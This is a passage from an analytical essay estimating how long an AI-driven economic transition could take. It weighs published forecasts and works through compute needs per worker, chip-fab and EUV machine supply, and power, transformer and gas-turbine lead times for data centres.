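Binder argues that slow adoption delays rapid growth without preventing it. He is right if the delay happens only once, but the transition could still take decades. If firms took 30 years to reorganise and the economy then grew at a continuous rate of 59% a year, a hundredfold expansion would finish in year 38. His argument fails if the same slow adjustment recurs with every new plant.

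Narayanan's argument suggests that much of the delay would come before AI can do nearly all jobs at a competitive cost. If AI has to learn jobs by doing them, it must already have worked in a large part of the economy by that point.

### A forecast from 2023

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argue that too many difficult things would have to happen in twenty years. Allyn-Feuer led AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had advised semiconductor firms. Their definition of transformative AGI requires AI to do nearly all valuable work for no more than human labor costs, and to be in use at scale, which is close to the end point of the transition. Each probability below assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

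| Needed by 2043 | Estimate in 2023 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The right algorithms | 60% | Unsettled, with rapid progress |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | Overtaken in programming and parts of mathematics |
| Human-level work for under $25 an hour | 16% | Overtaken for many single tasks |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Unsettled |
| A massive expansion of chips and power | 46% | Unsettled |
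| No serious delay from regulation or from AI itself | 63% | Unsettled |
| No derailment by war, pandemic or depression | 60% | Unsettled |

Multiplying the estimates gives 0.4%. (The last two rows combine five of the original ten steps.)

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI would need new techniques to learn skills that take people years of practice. Since then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has beaten every human on the company's two-hour coding exam, according to Jones. Binder reports that AI systems have started producing original proofs for long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. These advances do not cover physical skills or learning a particular job from experience.

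The cost estimate also looks less plausible now. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second and that AI would probably need within a factor of 10,000 of that. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for the brain is 100,000 to a million times lower. AI already transcribes speech, does routine translation and writes short programs far more cheaply than people do, so the forecast of expensive AI has been wrong for these tasks. It could still be right for whole occupations, and Binder says his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

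If both overtaken steps were certain for all work, the forecast would rise from 0.4% to 6%. If the expansion of chips and power were also certain, it would rise to 14%. Treating only that expansion as certain would raise the original forecast to just 0.9%, so construction is a smaller part of the argument than it seems.

The 46% for chips and power mostly reflects uncertainty about how much compute AI would need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think manufacturing would be easy if the world needed 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. They don't estimate how long construction would take in the hard case. Their deadline covers both AI's arrival and the construction, so missing it would not imply a long transition. They think success is much more likely after 2043.

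### Ideas, demand and institutions

Samuel Hammond, who wrote the Foundation for American Innovation essay, expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time. He struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year, partly because good ideas are getting harder to find. He cites an estimate that US research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to keep growth constant. This is a strong objection to forecasts in which AI researchers drive growth, but it doesn't affect Binder's estimate, which assumes no new technology.

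Hammond uses Qatar to illustrate diminishing returns. Employers there can hire almost unlimited numbers of migrants, so one more is worth little to them. But an automated economy would add tools and buildings along with the workers.

Demand is another limit. People have only 24 hours a day in which to consume, and a collector who already owns dozens of cars gets little from another. Hammond thinks that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's empty housing developments.

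This could eventually stop growth, but demand should last at least through a tenfold expansion, which by Binder's estimate would still not give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American. Lower demand would also reduce how much has to be built. If people were content with ten times today's output, the transition could finish without a hundredfold expansion, and AI could still do most of the work.

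Hammond's argument about institutions is harder to answer. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China's growth of around 10% a year as evidence that economies can expand quickly. Hammond replies that a person can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600. Growth of 30% a year in a rich country would mean rebuilding much of its industry within a few years, on privately owned land and under laws that let people object. He believes this would require new institutions and widespread violations of property rights. The growth would not happen if voters refused both.

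### Laws and local opposition

Governments could slow AI by limiting large training runs, restricting the data that companies use, or requiring human supervision in places such as hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because they would have to cover most of the world for decades while the cost of training AI fell. They point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out of the country anyway, and Britain had dropped the bans by the 1840s.

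Binder makes a similar argument about competition. If one US state bans the robots, investors can build next door, and if the United States bans them, China could gain a much larger industrial base. Bans might fail even if only a small country allowed the robots. A country that produced 1% of world output and grew at a continuous rate of 59% a year would match the whole world's present output in about eight years.

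The argument fails if the small country can't get the equipment. A few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so an agreement among those countries could hold back all the others, at least until they learned to make their own. Binder himself reports that the US government put export controls on an Anthropic model in 2026, days after its release. The controls were brief, but they show how quickly a government can act when it sees a security threat.

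Competition between countries also does little to persuade the people who live near a proposed power station. They put up with the noise and lose the land, while most of the profits go elsewhere. They may be able to stop a project through a local planning refusal or a long court case, without winning a national vote. As the economy doubles, more places have to accept a plant, so opposition could grow too.

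Nuclear power shows that growth in an industry can stall for decades. US nuclear capacity has stayed close to 100 gigawatts since about 1990, partly because of regulation and public opposition, although high costs and weak demand for electricity also contributed. China, by contrast, went from three reactors in 2000 to more than fifty. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite international controls because governments strongly wanted them. Military competition might well push governments to override objections to data centres and arms factories, but it gives them less reason to override objections to every mine and housing estate.

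The form of a restriction matters as much as its strictness. A permit process that delays each plant only slows exponential growth, but a fixed cap on total construction each year makes growth linear. Suppose authorities approved new capacity equal to 10% of today's stock every year. Capacity would be eleven times today's level after a century, and a hundredfold expansion would take 990 years. Even if they approved new capacity equal to all of today's stock every year, that expansion would take 99 years.

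A fixed number of human inspectors could have the same effect as a formal cap if every new plant needed their approval. Binder's reply about the last few human tasks would not apply, because the law would require human inspectors even if machines could do the work.

### Where an estimate of centuries could come from

The best-known estimate in centuries comes from the economist Robin Hanson. He informally asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human ability their own fields had covered in the previous twenty years, and reported in *The Age of Em* (2016) that a typical answer was 5% to 10%. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

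This estimates when AI will become capable, not how long construction would take afterwards. Hanson also collected the answers before modern language models existed, and progress has been much faster since then. His own model of the economy after AI's arrival suggests a faster transition. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40% once machines do most jobs.

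None of the models and forecasts described here derives centuries from the time needed to build chips, power stations and factories. The formula for the length of the transition gives the growth rates that would be necessary:

| Capital must grow | Over 100 years | Over 200 years | Over 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3% a year | 1.2% a year | 0.8% a year |
| 100 times | 4.6% a year | 2.3% a year | 1.5% a year |
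| 1,000 times | 6.9% a year | 3.5% a year | 2.3% a year |

At 2% a year, the long-run growth rate of US income per person, capital would take about 230 years to grow a hundredfold. Anyone who predicts that the transition will take centuries must therefore expect growth to stay near its present rate even after machines can replace workers. Construction times can't explain such slow growth, because the lag would have to be about a century to hold growth to 3%. A permanent cap on building could explain it, or a decision to consume nearly everything the machines produce.

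Jones and Tonetti also consider a future in which 3% of tasks always need people. Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, at which a hundredfold expansion would take more than nine centuries. But by then machines would be doing the other 97% of tasks, so the transition would be over if measured by the share of tasks automated.

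## How much compute would be needed, and how fast chip production can grow

On Binder's central assumptions, AI systems would need about 27 million large servers to replace the world's workforce. Those servers would have roughly five times the computing power that all AI chips combined are likely to have at the end of 2026. If computing power kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach that level in under two years. But some reasonable estimates of the compute needed per worker are a hundred times higher than Binder's, and chip factories take years to build.

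### Estimating from the brain

Nobody has measured how much compute it takes to replace a typical worker, so most estimates start from the human brain. The usual figure comes from Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, which summarizes research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second, or one petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s), would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software.

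The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between brain cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, for a total of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

Another method scales up from the retina, a part of the brain that computers can partly imitate. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times larger, depending on whether size is measured by mass, neurons, synapses or something else, so it would need 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith considers this only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because the networks may be much less efficient than they could be. He thinks there is a less than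 10% chance that matching the brain's abilities requires more than 10^21 operations a second.

These numbers are only a loose guide to AI. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not whether a better design could use fewer. The estimate also leaves out memory and training compute, and researchers may not find the right software.

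As a rough check, a current language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word fragment performs about 200 billion operations per fragment. At 100 fragments a second, far faster than anyone writes, it needs 2 × 10^13 operations a second, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central figure. This doesn't settle how much compute a worker's replacement would need, because a job might need many such streams at once and today's models can't do most jobs in full.

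### From one worker to the whole workforce

A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If AI workers share machines around the clock, each human worker's replacement needs an average of only 0.23 PFLOP/s. Binder's standard server contains eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, and has a rated speed of 30 PFLOP/s. For 3.5 billion workers, the calculation is:

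- 3.5 billion × 0.23 PFLOP/s = 805 million PFLOP/s
- 805 million ÷ 30 = 27 million servers
- 27 million × $425,000 = $11 trillion
- 27 million × 12 kilowatts = 320 gigawatts (GW)

The cost and power figures are realistic. Epoch AI puts Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which serves Anthropic, at $35 billion and 1.1 GW for the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, the Nvidia GPU that researchers use as a standard unit. This works out at $400,000 and 12.6 kW for every eight H100s' worth of computing power.

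The compute needed per worker is much less certain. The next table applies the same calculation to Carlsmith's whole range.

| Operations a second to match a brain | Servers | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 270,000 | $0.1 trillion | 3 GW |
| 10^15 | 27 million | $11 trillion | 320 GW |
| 10^16 | 270 million | $110 trillion | 3,200 GW |
| 10^17 | 2.7 billion | $1,100 trillion | 32,000 GW |

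The third row would cost about as much as the world produces in a year and use most of the electricity it now generates.

Binder's rating for the server is also generous. An eight-H100 server reaches 30 PFLOP/s only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that it can skip. Otherwise its peak is about 16 PFLOP/s. Chips running language models also spend much of their time waiting for data. If servers achieved 40% of the lower rating, the workforce would need about 126 million of them, nearly five times Binder's number, so the tenfold case is less pessimistic than it looks.

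However, the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. If the compute needed per worker fell ninefold each year, a requirement 100 times the central estimate would fall to that estimate in just over two years.

That pace may not apply to AI workers, because some of the drop in prices came from cheaper chips rather than from models that need less compute. The trend also measures how quickly prices fall for abilities that AI already has, so the first AI that could do a difficult job might still need an enormous amount of compute.

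### How a chip factory gets built

A chip factory, or fab, costs $10 billion to $25 billion and usually takes two to four years to build. Builders put up a concrete shell with a clean room inside, then install hundreds or thousands of machines. Turning a silicon disc, called a wafer, into finished chips requires thousands of processing steps and can take months.

At first many of the chips don't work. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and engineers often have to run real wafers to find the problem. Raising the yield, the share of chips that work, has historically taken one to two years for the most advanced chips.

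The Taiwanese company TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, citing a shortage of workers skilled in installing the equipment. It began volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years after construction started.

TSMC was much faster in Taiwan. It broke ground on Fab 18 in Tainan in January 2018 and was producing chips in volume by the second quarter of 2020, about two and a quarter years later, even though the fab was introducing a new generation of chips while Arizona was using an established process. The difference in build times suggests that AI able to do skilled installation work could save more than a year in places without experienced crews.

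Advanced fabs need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print a chip's finest features. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Assembling one takes four to five months, or seven to nine including setup in the fab. ASML (2026) estimates that it can make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027 and is investigating another 30% increase for 2028.

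This would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, up from 44 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML now expects demand to exceed even that.

The numbers are small, but each machine can print many chips. A current model has a top speed of 230 wafers an hour. If it averages two thirds of that, each wafer needs 14 EUV exposures, and a wafer yields 50 working H100s, one machine could support about 4.8 million H100s a year. The 27 million servers in the central case contain 215 million GPUs, which 65 machines could print in about eight months if they made nothing else. In practice, EUV machines are also used to make memory chips and chips for phones and laptops.

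Memory may be harder to supply. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so 215 million H100s would need about 17 billion gigabytes. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. If the same wafers were used for ordinary memory, they could supply more than six billion phones with 8 gigabytes each, or about five years of world phone sales.

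*Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Patel and Dean, 2025) cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese companies would ship fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because of limited domestic production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Memory makers are expanding quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects its equipment sales to them to rise by about 75% in 2026. ASML also says its leading customers expect demand for their chips to exceed supply until at least 2028. In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit the largest training runs before chip manufacturing did. The shortages since then suggest that power and chip manufacturing could both be limits at once.

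### Chips already installed

By the start of 2026, the AI chips sold worldwide had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that they needed over 10 GW of power. That is roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, less than half Binder's allowance, so newer chips might need considerably less than 320 GW to do the same work.

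Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, so about 10 million H100 equivalents were added that year. It also estimates that annual additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, with weak signs of further slowing. If additions grow 2.5-fold again, the world would add about 25 million in 2026 and finish the year with 40 million.

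The installed computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, before the current boom began, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. The number of chips rose by only 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful designs.

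Counting operations may understate the growth in useful work. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of agent capacity includes memory and the connections between chips as well as processing speed.

The current stock of chips makes the gap look much smaller than the 15 to 22 doublings that Restrepo's figures imply. At Binder's rating of the chip, 40 million H100s would provide about 150 times the world total that Restrepo took from 2023. Restrepo also cited higher estimates of the brain's computing power and gave every worker a dedicated machine, whereas Binder assumes that workers share machines.

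### Dividing the need by the supply

The table shows how long it would take to build enough chips for 3.5 billion workers, counting from the end of 2026. The calculation starts with a stock of 40 million H100 equivalents and output of about 38 million a year, and assumes no chips are retired.

| Compute needed per worker | Output grows 18% a year | Output grows 50% a year | Output grows 150% a year |
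|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 PFLOP/s | 3.4 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 2.3 PFLOP/s | 14 years | 7.8 years | 4.3 years |
| 23 PFLOP/s | 27 years | 13 years | 6.8 years |

The first column assumes that only the number of chips grows, at the highest rate a sceptical fab engineer expects. The middle column adds improvements in chip design of 27.5% a year, the rate at which GATE starts. The last column continues the recent 2.5-fold trend. If 30% of chips went out of use each year, as GATE also assumes, the times in the first column would rise to 6, 20 and 34 years, while those in the last would rise by only about four months.

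The recent trend will be hard to sustain because part of it comes from taking factory capacity from other products. Nvidia used about a fifth of TSMC's capacity in 2025, according to Patel and Dean, so taking all of it would allow only one fivefold increase.

If EUV capacity grows 23% a year and chip designs improve by 27.5% a year, AI's share of advanced production would have to rise by about 59% a year to keep output growing 2.5-fold annually. At that rate, the share would go from a fifth to 100% in three and a half years, and after that output would grow by 57% a year. The limit could come sooner, since TSMC also makes other companies' AI chips.

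Falling compute requirements would shorten the wait. If chips grow at a continuous rate g and the compute each worker needs falls at a rate h, need and supply meet after

ln(N/S)/(g + h)

years, where N is the compute needed at the start and S is the compute installed. In the tenfold case, N is about 54 times S. A stock growing 50% a year would take 9.8 years to catch up. If better software also halved the need every year, it would take 3.6 years.

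Not all of this time counts towards the transition to AI-dominated production, because companies are already building chips before AI can do nearly all work. If capable AI arrived at the end of 2030, enough chips for the central case would exist even in the slowest column, although many would be busy with other uses. In the hundredfold case, most of the chips would still need to be built.

### Would AGI speed up chipmaking?

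An engineer who develops AI tools for a US fab estimates that AGI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise growth in advanced chip output only from 14% a year to about 17% or 18% over the next two to three years. AI could analyse defects faster, but engineers would still have to wait for test wafers. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and some equipment faults appear only after weeks or months of running.

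The engineer thinks humanoid robots wouldn't change the estimate much. Advanced fabs already process wafers automatically and use people mainly for maintenance and repair. Technicians are scarce, but entry-level courses can take as little as eight to ten weeks.

The engineer calls the size of the speed-up a guess, and current plans suggest the guess is too low. ASML had sold roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025, and its planned deliveries would increase that total by 22% to 24% a year through 2028, without help from AGI. Chip output might grow more slowly because newer chips often need more EUV exposures per wafer, but ASML's next model is about 13% faster, and upgrades can speed up older machines.

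The estimate also includes robots mostly as fab technicians. They might matter more in the factories that make lenses and lasers for ASML, where new production lines need workers. The estimate also covers only the next two to three years. Most of the chips made in that time will come from fabs that already exist or are under construction, because a fab takes two to four years to build.

Labour accounts for 20% to 30% of the cost of a modern fab. In a standard model of production where labour's share is a quarter, output is proportional to L^0.25 × K^0.75, where L is labour and K is capital. A hundred times more labour with the same equipment would then raise output 3.2-fold. The gain in a highly automated fab would probably be much smaller, because extra workers would have little to do until new machines arrived.

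A shortage of skilled people could also limit chip production. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that the shortage makes a cumulative total of more than 10^36 operations unlikely by 2034. They think this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely, but still find a significant expansion plausible.

Their limit of 10^36 operations is far above what the workforce would need. At 0.23 PFLOP/s per worker, replacing everyone would take about 2.5 × 10^31 operations a year, so the limit would allow about 40,000 years of work. Even with a hundred times more compute per worker, it would allow 400 years. The limit therefore matters more for forecasts in which creating advanced AI takes enormous training runs. AI that could do the work of chip engineers would also ease the shortage of people.

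### Today's factories and long-run growth

Binder thinks chips need too little capital to hold back an automated economy. He adds that if fabs take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them earlier. A reader replied that spending might not expand such a complex industry quickly enough, and that the shortage might appear at the fourth doubling rather than the first.

Money alone doesn't look like the obstacle. According to Patel and Dean, Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have paid for all of TSMC's capital spending over the previous three years. They estimate that about $6 billion a year of TSMC's capital costs supports $200 billion of Nvidia's revenue. If a fab's equipment lasts five years, as they assume, that revenue depends on about $30 billion of equipment. Producing the hardware for 27 million servers over five years would take a little over seven times as much equipment,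 or about $220 billion worth. The United States was already spending $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure in 2025.

This underestimates the full cost because it leaves out memory fabs and the companies that make chipmaking equipment. But even several times that amount would be affordable if AI could replace most workers. Finding enough machines and people to install them would be harder.

Starting fabs earlier works in principle, but builders would have to commit to far more capacity than they already have. If capacity doubles every year and each fab takes three years to build, capacity will be eight times larger by the time fabs started today open, so builders must always have seven times the current capacity under construction. The next table gives this multiple for TSMC's two building times.

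| Growth in chip capacity | 2.25-year build, as in Tainan | 3.5-year build, as in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 14% a year | 0.3 times present capacity | 0.6 times |
| 50% a year | 1.5 times | 3.1 times |
| 100% a year | 3.8 times | 10 times |

Because fabs take so long to build, investors must commit to them years before they can see the demand, and a sudden decision to expand produces few extra chips at first.

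The supply of EUV machines shows how slowly growth in chip production might pick up. The world will have about 365 of these machines by the end of 2026. Doubling that number in 2027 would take another 365, but ASML plans to make 85. If capable AI arrived at the end of 2027 and helped ASML and its suppliers double their output every year from then on, the total number of machines would grow by about 38% in 2028 and 55% in 2029, assuming none were retired.

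| Year | EUV machines delivered | Total at year end | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 23% |
| 2028 | 170 | 620 | 38% |
| 2029 | 340 | 960 | 55% |
| 2030 | 680 | 1,640 | 71% |
| 2031 | 1,360 | 3,000 | 83% |

Even on this very optimistic path, total EUV capacity takes four years to approach annual doubling. Both sides could therefore be right about different periods. The engineer describes the first two or three years after AGI, when existing plants and orders determine most output, while Binder describes an economy that already has enough lens factories, EUV machines and fabs to keep expanding together.

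Chipmakers could fill part of the gap with immersion lithography, an older technology that uses longer-wavelength light and produces somewhat less advanced chips. ASML can make about 130 immersion machines in 2026, twice its EUV capacity, and also plans to add 30% for 2027. Chips made this way do fewer operations per watt, so using them would ease the shortage of EUV machines but require more electricity for the same amount of computing.

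Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip production could eventually grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. The tenfold case needs only 54 times the computing power expected at the end of 2026.

The most useful evidence would be a measurement of how much compute AI systems use to complete whole jobs to an employer's standard. A result near 0.23 PFLOP/s per worker would make chips a minor cause of delay, even if the engineer is right about growth. At 23 PFLOP/s per worker, the length of the transition could differ by decades depending on who is right about fabs.

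ASML's output would help settle that dispute. The engineer would expect much faster growth if AI helped ASML go from making about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Without AI, ASML's present plans would raise output to only about 110 a year by 2028. The time from installing equipment to reaching full yield would be another good test, since AI can speed up the analysis of defects but can't shorten the time wafers take to pass through the fab.

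Binder could test his claim by giving chips and chipmaking equipment separate entries in his model, with their own capital needs and construction lags. He has said this should be easy. It would show whether the tables' broad categories hide a shortage, although he would still have to assume how fast suppliers such as ASML could expand.

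## How quickly power and data centres can be built

The 27 million servers in Binder's central case would draw about 320 gigawatts (GW) around the clock, two thirds of the average electricity use of the United States. A developer can build a large data centre in about two years. Getting power to it often takes longer, because American buyers wait about two and a half years for a large transformer and more than five for a large gas turbine. They spend most of that time queuing behind other customers, so the delay to the transition depends on how fast those queues could clear.

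### One data centre from site to operation

Suppose a developer wants to open a 1 GW data centre in the United States. It would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

The developer first needs land and local planning approval. This step has no typical length, since a county may approve a project within months or refuse it. Developers can order equipment before they have the permit. The trade publication pv magazine reports that some firms pay a premium to reserve production slots at transformer factories before they have settled on a site.

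The next step is a grid connection. Grid operators handle requests to draw power separately from requests to supply it, and the best American figures are for power plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that in 2025 the median plant took well over three years to get a signed connection agreement and over five to start operating, according to the American Public Power Association. In 2005 the median time in the queue was 20 months, according to Advanced Energy United's *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026). A data centre doesn't join this queue, but a 1 GW site usually needs new power plants that do. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that local grids have no spare capacity on that scale.

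Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines and lower it again for customers. *Making the connection* (2025), a survey by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, gives an average wait of 128 weeks for a power transformer in the second quarter of 2025. Generator step-up transformers, the kind power plants need, took 143 weeks, and switchgear, which controls and cuts off the current, took 44.

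If a developer needs a new gas plant, the longest wait is for the turbine. Large turbines now take more than five years from order to delivery, and smaller ones 18 to 36 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026).

Building a data centre takes 18 to 24 months, according to *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built* (Goldman, CNN, 2026). In the last stage, commissioning, engineers test the power and cooling systems, then install the servers and fix their faults. They can do this one hall at a time while builders finish the rest of the site.

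The next table assumes that the developer gets a permit at once and starts everything else on the same day.

| Source of power | What takes longest | Time until power is available |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity on the grid | Power transformer | About 2.5 years |
| Small gas turbines on site | Turbines or the building | 1.5 to 3 years |
| New plant connected to the grid | Grid connection | About 5 years |
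| New plant with large gas turbines | Turbines | Over 5 years |

The second row holds only if the site can manage without a large transformer. Completing the steps one after another takes much longer. A power company that waits three years for its connection agreement before ordering a step-up transformer would receive the transformer almost six years after applying for the connection.

### How much of the wait is a queue

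A transformer's lead time combines the queue with the time needed to fill the order. If a factory has B unfilled orders, makes C transformers a year and needs b years to fill an order once it starts, a new customer waits

B/C + b

years. New factories raise C, which shortens the first part. Only faster engineering, supply and manufacturing can shorten the second.

Waits for transformers rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Transformers didn't become much harder to make in those three years, so nearly all of the extra 70 weeks must be time spent in the queue.

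The remaining 50 weeks are probably close to b. Work on the factory floor takes around three months, but the maker also has to design each unit, buy the steel and copper, and test and ship it. In POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers, claims he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. He denies that there is any shortage and blames utilities for buying only from familiar manufacturers. The magazine notes that his claim is hard to check, but his delivery time is close to the whole wait in 2021. New factories could therefore cut a wait of several years to about one year, but not to three months.

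The average wait for a gas turbine rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025, so roughly three years or more of the 2025 wait is time spent queuing behind other orders.

Applicants in the grid queue, by contrast, are waiting for engineering studies and new lines as well as for other applicants. Most of the plants in the queue will never be built, so grid engineers spend much of their time studying projects that developers later withdraw. Of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%.

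A federal rule adopted in 2023 gives priority to the projects that are most ready to build, and it seems to be working. Developers withdrew 733 GW of proposals in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 for those that opened in 2025. Developers who withdrew projects did so after 21 months, compared with 40 months in 2024, which leaves engineers more time for the remaining projects. Half a year of data is limited evidence, but the trend is encouraging.

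AI could shorten the studies further, and several grid operators already use automation for them. It would do less to shorten the roughly two years between the agreement and the plant's opening, when crews have to build the plant and often new lines. The US transmission network grew by only 3% over the past decade, according to Chen's *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction*.

A queue that clears delays the transition once, but the year it takes to fill an order acts as a construction lag and permanently slows growth.

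### How fast the factories are growing

The wait for gas turbines is growing because orders exceed output, and the gap is still widening. Buyers ordered about 103 GW in 2025, 72% more than in 2024. Wood Mackenzie puts the 2025 total at 110 GW, but manufacturers worldwide can build only 60 to 70 GW a year. Each year that orders exceed output by 40 GW adds about seven months to the wait.

Demand has risen since. JP Morgan estimates that buyers ordered 38 GW of turbines in the second quarter of 2026, up 29% from the first, according to UA.News' *China urges turbine makers to offer products to overseas data centers*. Orders over the six months total 67 GW, about as much as the world can make in a year.

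Gas turbine makers are expanding slowly. GE Vernova, the largest, plans to grow from about 20 GW a year in 2026 to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, or 11% a year, according to Kim (2026), in *가스터빈 주문 밀려드는데…두산, 연 12기로 충분할까*. The Korean firm Doosan plans to raise output from 8 large turbines a year to 12 by 2028, or 22% a year, from a much lower base. S&P Global expects the whole industry's capacity to rise by roughly 30% by 2030, or about 7% a year over four years, according to Arab News' *Middle East gas-fired capacity poised to reach 530 GW by 2035*.

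New suppliers may add to the supply of gas turbines. Italy's Ansaldo has returned to the U.S. market (Patel, 2026), and China's Dongfang Electric has agreed to supply 30 turbines, totalling over 2.1 GW, for data centres in Canada.

Transformer makers have announced about $1.8 billion of new capacity for the North American market since 2023, but a new plant can take years to build. In September 2025, Hitachi Energy announced what will be the largest American plant for big power transformers. A spokesman told Manufacturing Dive that construction would begin before the end of that year, but the company did not break ground until 29 June 2026 (Hitachi Energy, 2026). It still expects to open the plant by 2028, up to three years after the announcement.

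Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year, takes a year to fill an order once it starts work, and has 150 orders waiting, so a new customer waits 2.5 years. The owner decides to build a second factory of the same size, which opens three years later. If customers keep ordering 100 a year, the backlog then shrinks by 100 a year and clears in another 1.5 years, or 4.5 years after the owner decided to build. If orders instead double when the second factory opens and stay at that level, the backlog remains at 150.

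*Mind the gap*, by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, reports that Wood Mackenzie expects the US shortage of step-up transformers to fall from over 700 units in 2025 to 140 by 2030. This only partly supports the view that queues are temporary, because the forecast also assumes weaker demand from wind and solar farms. An economy trying to double its electricity supply would not see demand weaken in this way.

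### Why makers hesitate

A turbine factory takes decades to pay for itself, so a few years of high demand are not enough to justify building one. In the early 2000s, turbine makers expanded for a boom in electricity demand that then collapsed, which nearly bankrupted some of them. They got another warning in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that it claimed used 40% less energy per task. Turbine makers' share prices fell, according to pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026).

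Their caution is reasonable on present forecasts. S&P Global expects the world to add 96 GW of gas plants in 2030 and then about 60 GW a year through the middle of the century. If makers raise capacity by 30%, to around 85 GW a year, more than a quarter of it would be idle once additions fall to 60 GW.

Shortages also raise manufacturers' profits. In *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, Wood Mackenzie reports that profit margins on power transformers have quadrupled. High margins normally attract new factories, but they also give existing makers a reason not to expand too quickly. Kim describes Doosan weighing a larger market share against the lower prices that would follow if everyone expanded at once.

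Transformer production also faces physical obstacles. *Transformer troubles*, by Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske, lists a lack of skilled workers, scarce copper windings, and utilities that insist on custom designs. The United States has only one producer of the special steel for transformer cores, according to the National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. Insulation is also scarce, so Hitachi Energy is building a factory for it in Ontario, due in 2028, according to T&D World's *Powering the Grid*.

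AI companies could overcome the commercial hesitation by paying more. Judging by Amazon's New Carlisle site, 1 GW of data centre costs about $32 billion. Some $21 billion of that is chips, which lose their value in about three years, so each month they sit without power wastes nearly $600 million. New gas capacity costs about $3,000 per kilowatt, or $3 billion for 1 GW, after rising 50% in six months. Paying double would be worthwhile if the power came on five or six months sooner.

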